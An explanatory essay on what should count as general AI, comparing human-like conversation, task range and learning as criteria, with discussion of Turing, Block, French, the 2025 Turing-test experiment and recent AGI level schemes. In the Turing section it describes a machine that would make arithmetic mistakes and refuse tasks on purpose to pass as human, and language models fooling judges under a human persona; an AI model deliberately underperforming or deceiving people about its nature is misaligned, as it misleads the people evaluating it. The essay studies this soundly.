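# What should count as general AI: human-like conversation, a wide range of tasks, or the ability to learn new ones

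## The term "general AI" and the three criteria proposed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), often called "general AI", is an AI system whose intelligence extends beyond one task or field. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, companies such as OpenAI now describe it as their ultimate goal, and claims to have reached it are increasingly common. The people who make and dispute those claims have never agreed on what a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

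Suppose a client gives an AI system the survey of a plot, a budget and a list of wishes. The system designs a house, checks the drawings against the building code, applies for a permit, answers the permit office's queries and obtains the permit. The client calls this general AI because the work included design, structural calculation, law and correspondence with officials, none of which a chess program could do. Her engineer disagrees. He suspects that the system was trained on thousands of plans and permit files and would fail at a line of work they did not cover. The two may agree about everything the system did and still disagree about whether it is general AI, because the client is counting the kinds of work it can do, while the engineer wants to know whether it could learn another. A neighbour might ignore both criteria and ask only whether he could chat with the system for an evening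 without noticing that it was a machine.

### Some vocabulary

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not have played draughts or drawn a house. General AI is the contrasting term, but there is a wide range between the two. The house system falls within that range because it does the work of several trades, but only for one product.

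A criterion is the property a system must have to count as general, and a test is a way of getting evidence that it has that property. For drivers, the criterion is the ability to drive safely in traffic, and the test is a short outing with an examiner, which can pass unsafe drivers and fail good ones who are nervous. Suggested tests for general AI go back decades. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later proposal, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak according to Scientific American, is that a machine should walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. This test relies on the assumption that a machine able to find the kettle and cups in an unfamiliar kitchen could do many other things too, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

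Inferring a capability from one instance is often a mistake. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates, warns that people who credit a system with a capability have often seen only one instance of it and have no evidence that the system is proficient in most cases. One permit for one house is one such instance.

Competence is what a system can already do, and adaptivity is how readily it learns to do new things. An accountant who knows the tax rules of forty countries is at first far more useful than a colleague who knows only one country's rules but can master any other's in two weeks. If half of those forty countries rewrite their tax codes, the quick learner may be the better hire. Someone who sees only correct tax returns cannot tell which accountant prepared them. Designers can also build competence directly into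 a machine, which nobody can do with a person, so a machine's finished work is weaker evidence of a capacity to learn than a person's would be.

The distinction matters for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because of how developers make them. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across enormous quantities of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes the model more useful. The developer then fixes the parameters and releases the model. When a person types a request, the model generates a reply fragment by fragment. The request and any documents that come with it affect the reply, but they ordinarily don't change the parameters.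 Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the store of knowledge as "frozen" once training is over. A newly released model therefore has a great deal of competence, but how adaptive it is depends partly on whether making good use of an unfamiliar document for one session counts as learning.

### Two signs from 1637

Two of the criteria now proposed for general AI are much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and imitated human actions as far as was practically possible. He gave two separate signs by which anyone could tell that they were not people.

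One criterion was conversation. Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, and even words that fit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to reply to whatever is said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. He added that magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood.

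The other sign was uneven performance. Descartes wrote that a machine might do many things as well as any of us or better, but would fail at others, and those failures would expose it as a machine. He argued that reason is "an universal instrument" we can use on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could hold enough arrangements to act in every situation in life as reason lets us. His example of one-sided excellence was the clock, which is only wheels and weights but measures time more exactly than we do. He also applied the argument to animals. If outdoing us at one thing proved that a creature had a mind, the animals that do so would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything.

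Descartes's example of the clock is close to the modern idea of narrow AI, with Deep Blue as the modern equivalent, and his contrast between it and human reason resembles the one now drawn between narrow and general AI. His premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of organs for each action is dated. A language model uses the same parameters, set by a common training process, for both contract law and sonnets. Descartes assumed that a builder would have to put in each arrangement individually, and he did not consider a machine that acquires them. He also did not offer learning as a separate sign, although "all the occurrences of life" must include some that nobody has met before.

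On the usual reading, Descartes meant his tests to show whether or not a creature has reason, so a machine that passed would have it. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that he meant them only as negative tests. Failure shows that reason is not behind the behaviour, but success does not show that it is, because Descartes also held that blind mechanism can produce the same outward behaviour as reason. Newman compares this to a row of dominoes, whose last piece falls in the same way whether a lever or a person set off the first. If Newman is right, Descartes kept his criterion, having reason, separate from his tests, which could rule reason out but never establish it. The engineer is in a similar position with the house, since he cannot tell from the permit how the system got it.

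### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each destabilise the balance between military powers. Gubrud wrote it for a nanotechnology conference, and only part of it is about AI. He defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. These systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

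Gubrud drew the line there for strategic reasons. He argued that people limit the scale of industry and war because they tire, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle would remove that limit, however they worked inside. His criterion is therefore the range of tasks a machine can do, measured against human work. The definition does not mention conversation, and it refers to learning only through the word "acquire". Gubrud is more struck by the fact that a finished machine can be copied without a "20-year educational process".

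Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and the term that spread had a separate origin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book on how to build AI that would match or exceed human beings across a broad range of abilities. They had been calling it "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better title. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but came to think it was better than the alternatives. A few years later, someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang dates it to 2006, but the copyright page has 2007.

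According to Wang, mainstream AI turned from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original aim had proved so hard. Many of the researchers who wanted to take up that aim again saw AGI as the old "AI", with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI. Goertzel and Pennachin concede in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that such research had a bad reputation by then, as if it were an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine.

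Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to the name. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them and did not fit Deep Blue, a strong chess player. The phrase also had a fixed meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "Human-level AI" was coming into use at academic workshops, but Goertzel and Pennachin raised an objection that still has force. Humans are good at some sorts of task and poor at others, so it is hard to say what "human level" would mean for a system that does not work like a human mind. "General intelligence" at least had a place in psychology already, as the *g* factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

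Goertzel and Pennachin write in their preface that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term" and that researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. They instead offer a description that they call loose. An AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when its makers created it. This description combines two criteria, handling a wide range of tasks and learning new ones. In the introductory chapter, they again describe the goal as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself autonomously, but they do not mention learning.

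Learning also mattered to Pennachin and Goertzel. The same chapter discusses the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that these were not really general problems because "there is no learning involved". Wang and Goertzel went further in 2007. They explained that by AGI they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", not one that can solve every kind of problem. A system could meet that description while being able to do very little so far.

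About forty researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. Wang reports that participants in the book and the workshop did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it. They did share the conviction that intelligence is a many-sided whole which applies to various situations, and that researchers should study it as a whole. A 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, still reviewed mathematical, engineering and biological approaches to defining AGI. Wang now finds that the most widely accepted reading of "general" is the ability to solve all the problems that humans can solve. He traces many of the current debates about language models to that reading, which favours them. The 2007 reading by Wang and Goertzel favours them much less clearly, because what a model can do at its release does little to show whether it is general in that sense.

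### The three criteria

Some people call a system general only if it copies the brain's structure, and others only if it is conscious. Gubrud required neither, and nor do the criteria that the client, the engineer and the neighbour were applying to the house system. Under the conversation criterion, a system is general if it can talk as a human does about whatever comes up. Under the range criterion, it is general if it can perform a wide variety of the tasks for which people use their intelligence. Under the learning criterion, it is general if it can learn new tasks. Peter Voss, a contributor to the 2007 book, bases his own definition on this last criterion.

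## Human-like conversation as the criterion

The neighbour who wants to chat with the house system for an evening is applying a looser version of a test that is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. He proposed that question as a substitute for "Can machines think?".

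In the version that later became standard, the other player is a human being and the judge has to say which of the two is the machine. Turing's own criterion was whether interrogators go wrong as often when a machine plays as when both players are human. Popular accounts often add that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. That figure comes from another passage, which, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, was a forecast about machines around the year 2000. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would by then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

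### From talk to general ability

Turing was asking whether machines can think, decades before anyone spoke of AGI. But he supplied the main premise for using his imitation game as a test of generality when he wrote that question and answer suits "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

The argument starts from the premise that a conversation can turn to any subject, which is also why Descartes chose conversation as one of his two signs. The interrogator picks the subjects and the machine does not know them beforehand, so it can converse like a human only if it is ready for any subject. That readiness requires general ability, so a machine that converses like a human must have it.

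The first premise is true, but talking about a task is different from doing it. Turing accepted this for physical feats, letting his players brag about their strength or heroism without having to demonstrate either. He had good reason to leave out strength and looks, which have little to do with thinking. But a system might also talk at length about building codes and be unable to produce a drawing that complies with one. A typed conversation can test intellectual work such as a proof, a computer program or a letter to the permit office, but only if the interrogator asks for it, waits for it and can check it.

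The step from a machine holding its own in conversation to its being ready for every subject is weaker. A judge hears it discuss only a few subjects and has to infer how it would do on the rest. As with finished work, that inference is less safe about a machine than about a person.

Another difficulty with the imitation game is that the judge cannot tell whether a player that refuses a task or gets it wrong could have done it. In Turing's specimen answers, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying he never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, he takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because deadly accuracy would give it away. A good player will therefore sometimes refuse tasks it could do and get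 others wrong on purpose, and it may also refuse tasks it could not do.

### Whether Turing meant a definition

How serious these gaps are depends on whether passing the game is meant to define intelligence or only to be evidence of it. A single mindless winner would refute the definition. If passing is only evidence, one odd case matters much less, and the question is how often the evidence is misleading.

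Turing's text mostly suggests that he was not defining thinking, though many readers have taken him to be. In *The Turing Test* (2000), a review of the test's first fifty years, the psychologist Robert French calls it an operational definition, meaning one that equates a property with the result of a measuring procedure. But Turing declines to define "thinking" and says that he will replace the question instead. He also considers the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a man's and lose the game for that reason. He calls this objection very strong and answers only that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays well. So he took winning to be enough and drew no conclusion from losing, whereas a definition would also have required him to say that a machine that loses does not think.

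Turing's reply to Geoffrey Jefferson fits this reading. Jefferson had said in a lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that the game, without its third player, was already in use as the viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Examiners treat an oral examination as evidence about a candidate and know that it can be wrong. But Turing also refers in passing to "our criterion for 'thinking'", so the paper is not perfectly consistent, and it may be a mistake to expect it to be. His friend Robin Gandy remembered it as propaganda more than philosophy, written quickly and with enjoyment to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour.

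### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a machine that could converse on any subject without general ability. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, since the language has a finite number of words and nobody types infinitely fast. Block imagines a large and clever team listing every such conversation in which the second party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the stored list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

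This machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge asks. If the judge teaches it a card game and then proposes a round, the list includes conversations in which the replies show a grasp of the rules. Yet the machine only looks up replies, so any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

The table would have to be enormous. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation contains perhaps 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

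(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>.

Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, and the total falls to 10<sup>750</sup>, still far too many to store, since the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. At the same pace, the judge has time for about four remarks in a five-minute chat, and the table needs about 10<sup>60</sup> entries, or about ten billion for every atom in the Earth.

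Block argues that the machine is a valid counterexample even if it is physically impossible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent, at least in conversation, just is having the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, that must hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He adds that a machine of this kind may be possible after all. People lose the thread, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to match them could use a much smaller table and some conversational tricks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply, disputes his diagnosis, arguing that if the machine lacks intelligence, the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes.

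Block's answer works against conversation as a definition, but it barely weakens conversation as evidence. A signature on a cheque is good evidence of who wrote it, even though a perfect forgery is conceivable. Similarly, someone who talks to a system to find out what it can do needs to consider only the systems that could really be producing the replies. A table that could sustain an hour of free conversation is physically impossible, and that is a good reason to rule it out when conversation is used as evidence.

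Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. Their parameters could not hold even the five-minute list, and they compose sentences that nobody stored. But they learned from an immense quantity of human writing, so their answers may still echo the intelligence of the people who wrote it. In Block's second example, a man plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His chess is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own intelligence because it echoes someone else's. Block allows that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. However, a judge cannot tell from a fluent answer whether the intelligence behind it is the machine's own or an echo, which is the engineer's suspicion about the house system.

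### Understanding is a separate question

John Searle's objection to the Turing test is often confused with Block's. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching shapes with other shapes, and he passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that the man understands no Chinese and that a computer running a program is in the same position. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad similarly argues that being indistinguishable from a human pen pal is not enough for having a mind.

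Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's Chinese room understands anything, but a dispute over general AI can proceed without an answer. Searle accepts that the room can converse like a person. Even if he is right that nothing in it understands the conversation, the room can still answer questions about cookery, contract law and bridges, so the lack of understanding does not make it narrower. A creature might also understand a few things thoroughly and be useless at everything else. Searle's argument is about whether a system understands, which is a separate question from how many things it can do or learn. The argument would matter for general AI only if a lack of understanding made systems fail at some range of tasks, and that can be checked by looking at how they perform on those tasks.

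### French's seagulls

An intelligent machine could fail the Turing test, which is a different problem from Block's mindless machine that passes. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they devise a test. They will watch a real seagull on one radar screen and the supposed flying machine on another, and if they can never tell which is which, the machine flies. The test correctly rules out soap bubbles and snowballs, but it also rules out helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds, because it detects only flying as a Nordic seagull does it.

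French thinks the Turing test has the same defect, and he describes questions that would exploit it. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such delays in a group of volunteers the day before, set both players the same task and pick as the human the one whose timings are closer to the volunteers' average. She could also ask both players to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. Most people brought up in the same culture would give similar answers, but they could not fully explain why, because the answers come from associations built up over a lifetime. French calls such questions subcognitive because they probe the unconscious level beneath deliberate thought.

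French argues that nobody could forbid only questions of this sort, because ordinary questions about analogies, jokes or poetry draw on the same associations. These associations depend even on the body. He asks the reader to imagine people exactly like us except that their eyes are on their knees. They would experience cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers differently, so their associations would differ from ours. A patient interrogator could detect this difference, though nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

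French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but denied that the test was useful for finding intelligence in general. For that, he suggested looking at how well a system forms concepts, makes analogies and learns. He also predicted that no computer could pass a rigorous version of the test without having experienced the world as humans do, and repeated this prediction in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000). Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer the questions in such a test by using statistical information.

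Language models have made Turney's side of that exchange look much stronger, because the human writing they learn from contains many of people's associations. But the objection does not depend on the prediction that machines would fail such questions. If a model rates "Flugly" just as we do, it has matched a human peculiarity, and we have learned very little about how many kinds of work it can do.

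### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-player game with modern systems and published the results in *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025). According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, 284 people each completed eight rounds, with the roles of interrogator and witness assigned at random. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses on a split screen, one human and one machine, and after five minutes had to identify the human. An interrogator who could not tell them apart would pick the machine half the time.

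The four systems were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, both recent at the time, and two older baselines, GPT-4o and ELIZA. ELIZA, the 1960s program whose tricks Block had in mind, scans for key words. If someone mentions a father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of rounds, significantly more often than they chose the actual human. They chose LLaMa, given the same instructions, in 56% of rounds, which is not significantly different from 50%. They chose ELIZA in 23% and GPT-4o in 21%.

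The persona mattered a great deal. Without it, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of rounds and LLaMa in 38%, according to the Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper report *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. The persona instructions gave the model a manner of speaking, a tone and social details that made it seem less perfect. By the same account, a natural tone, some humour, the occasional incomplete answer and a little hesitation convinced people, rather than skill in logic or mathematics.

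These figures count heavily against conversation as a criterion of generality. GPT-4.5 has the same parameters with and without the persona. The persona instructions doubled its success rate without teaching it any new tasks, so the test mostly measured manner. Interrogators also took the two baselines, GPT-4o and ELIZA, for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can translate, write programs and explain tax law and ELIZA can do none of these.

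A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of rounds, so they were detecting some difference between the players but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They had an idea of how a person chats, and GPT-4.5 fit that idea better than the real people did.

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine 64% of the time when it had no persona, below the 70% maximum he predicted.

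The result has been found in more than one group of participants, including students at the University of California, San Diego, and paid volunteers from the research platform Prolific. The version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026) includes a separate replication in which some conversations ran to 15 minutes, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports nearly 500 participants in total. An earlier and much larger game gave similar evidence. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and *Who are you?* reports that they guessed right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of those with a model.

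Researchers have mostly declined to conclude that the machines are intelligent. *RogueAI* (2026) suggests this is because the test assumed that fluent, fitting text is a scarce sign of thought, and such text is no longer scarce. That is fair, although a critic could complain that people devalued the test only after a machine had passed it. But French published his objection thirty-five years before that, and Block published his even earlier, so the complaint is at most partly right.

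### Would a harder test repair it?

Many people who still favor the criterion say that the tests AI has passed were too easy. One response to the abstract of *Large language models pass the Turing test* on the Effective Altruism Forum was that nobody should say AI has passed until it does so under stricter conditions. Some forecasting questions about general AI require a long, adversarial Turing test. The usual proposal is to give experts several hours and tell them to try as hard as they can to expose the AI.

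A longer conversation is harder to pass with a lookup table or simple tricks. By Block's figures, each further remark from the judge multiplies the size of the table by 10<sup>15</sup>, and he agrees that ELIZA rarely fools anyone for long if they set out to explore its capacities. The benefit of length is less clear for language models. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to pick out the human conversation from discussions among several users, and they were right 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge overall, though accuracy seemed to rise with length up to a point and then fall. This is weak evidence about what a determined interrogator could do in an afternoon, because it is easier to go wrong when recognising a human discussion than when cross-examining.

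It is also unclear who the experts should be. *Inverse Turing Bench* reports that in Jones and Bergen's data, people's age, how much they said they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots did not consistently predict how well they judged. People who study these systems for a living might do much better than frequent users. Replacing the human judge with a machine has not helped so far. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven language models from around mid-2025 ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that the models recognised another machine in only three of 49 conversations when that machine had minimal instructions to act human, and never when it had detailed ones.

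If a system passed a week of questioning by a panel of skilled and hostile judges, that would be strong evidence of general ability, at least in work that people can do in writing. The judges would have asked for proofs, contracts and explanations of unfamiliar material, and no known trick would have been enough to pass.

Better judges do not make a failure more informative about generality, because they also get better at noticing irrelevant differences from humans. One judge might time the responses to "bread" and "butter" and find the wrong pattern, and another might notice that the witness knows the case law of too many countries. Both would correctly identify a machine without showing that it lacks general intelligence. A system that could run a mine, design a bridge and learn a new trade in a week would still fail if it could not convincingly pretend to have had a childhood. Passing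 for human is therefore not necessary for general AI, just as Turing conceded from the start that it is not necessary for thinking. Nor is it sufficient in the short, casual tests that machines have passed. Passing a long, hostile test might be good enough evidence in practice, but Block's table still prevents it from serving as a definition.

One could tell the judges to ignore whether the witness seems human and to say only whether it is as intelligent as an average person. Block considered this change and thought it futile, because it uses the notion of intelligence to define intelligence, and because judges might mark a machine down merely for a machine-like style of thought. It would be better to have the judges ask questions whose answers can be checked. They could set problems from forty trades, or teach the witness something new and test how well it uses it. The engineer would learn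 a good deal about the house system from either test. But the judges would then be testing range or learning rather than human-like conversation, and the witness would lose no marks for sounding like a machine.

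## Performing a wide range of tasks as the criterion

This criterion judges a machine by how many different tasks it can do, whether or not it seems human. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and until then the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered this test more demanding than Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enrol at a university, take the classes and earn a degree.

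Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do. A high fraction would not show that any one machine was general, because engineers could reach it by building a separate machine for every job. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and he hoped that such a system would pass his test.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the systems must do better than people, but more lenient because they need to do so at only most of the work. The plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether one machine must meet the definition alone.

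In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues credit this definition with ignoring how a system works inside and with offering a yardstick, economic value. They doubt that this yardstick captures all of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, although they can show up indirectly in book sales or in a chief executive's career. Whether people are paid for a task also depends partly on circumstance. Looking after a toddler takes the same abilities in a nursery, where it is paid work, as it does at home, where it is unpaid.

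Morris and colleagues also object that a system creates economic value only once somebody puts it to work, which law or public opinion may prevent. A machine that could do everything a notary does would then not count, because the law reserves the work for people. One might reply on OpenAI's behalf that the charter need not be read that way, since a machine can outperform notaries in a trial without ever practising. It is less clear whether the charter covers physical work. Cleaning houses is economically valuable, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that the charter was not meant to cover such work.

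### The levels of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions, then proposed a scheme with two axes, generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how high that standard is compared with people. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and an "exceptional" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

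"Levels of AGI" divides each level of performance into a narrow and a general version. Among narrow systems, it rates Deep Blue as exceptional and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman. Competent AGI, which the paper considers the best match for many earlier definitions, would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it.

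*Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI as of September 2023, because they were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. The paper's September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level, formerly "virtuoso", but kept this rating and its 2023 date, so the rating doesn't cover later models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports the scheme as placing current systems at competent narrow AI and at no level of AGI, when the original table lists ChatGPT in the general column.

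The comparison group changes with the task. A system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and by the same rule its tax advice would be compared with that of people who know tax law. No human being is competent across a list made up mostly of professional work, since nobody is at once a median tax lawyer, translator and structural engineer, but a great many people are competent across a list made up mostly of tasks like reading a timetable and writing a letter of complaint. How hard it is to be a competent AGI therefore depends heavily on the list, and Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply one. They thought that choosing the tasks required many more institutions and disciplines than their own.

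They also leave open what share of the tasks a system must master. They write that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but shortly afterwards they say the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. A system that completes 120 of 200 tasks would meet the first standard but probably not the second. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list in advance everything a general intelligence might do.

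Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to the original scheme's having only two, narrow and general. A system that does the work of five trades fits neither category well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no agreed procedure for changing the original scheme's levels or choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. This is a reasonable worry, since that laboratory also builds AI systems.

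Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality because, they argue, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Yet they leave open whether a system must always be able to do certain tasks, "such as metacognitive tasks", which they say include learning. A system that cannot learn could still score 99.5% if learning were one of 200 tasks on a list, but it would not be general if learning were a prerequisite.

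### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did supply a list. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about those systems. They define AGI as an AI system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The system needs the abilities that such people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. They leave economic value out of the definition, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

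They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many different mental tests to large numbers of people. Some scores tend to rise and fall together. People who do well on one memory test, for example, usually do well on others. A statistical method called factor analysis uses these patterns to group narrow abilities into broad ones, and most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow the resulting classification.

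Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided each ability's points among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player has to discover an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, with full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. GPT-4 scored zero in all five.

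The results that Hendrycks and colleagues report for the two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025, are as follows.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing text, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
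| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas readily, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, talking naturally, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
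| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. A difference of one point hardly matters, because people grade the systems by hand from descriptions and sample questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions with automatic marking, because a developer can train a model to do well on those questions without it having the ability they are meant to test.

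It is less clear that 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. The sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Many good lawyers could not answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score describes somebody highly proficient in every area tested, which is more than having a degree. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels of Morris and colleagues, existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the whole of human cognition. Testing a few hundred graduates would show where well-educated adults fall on this scale.

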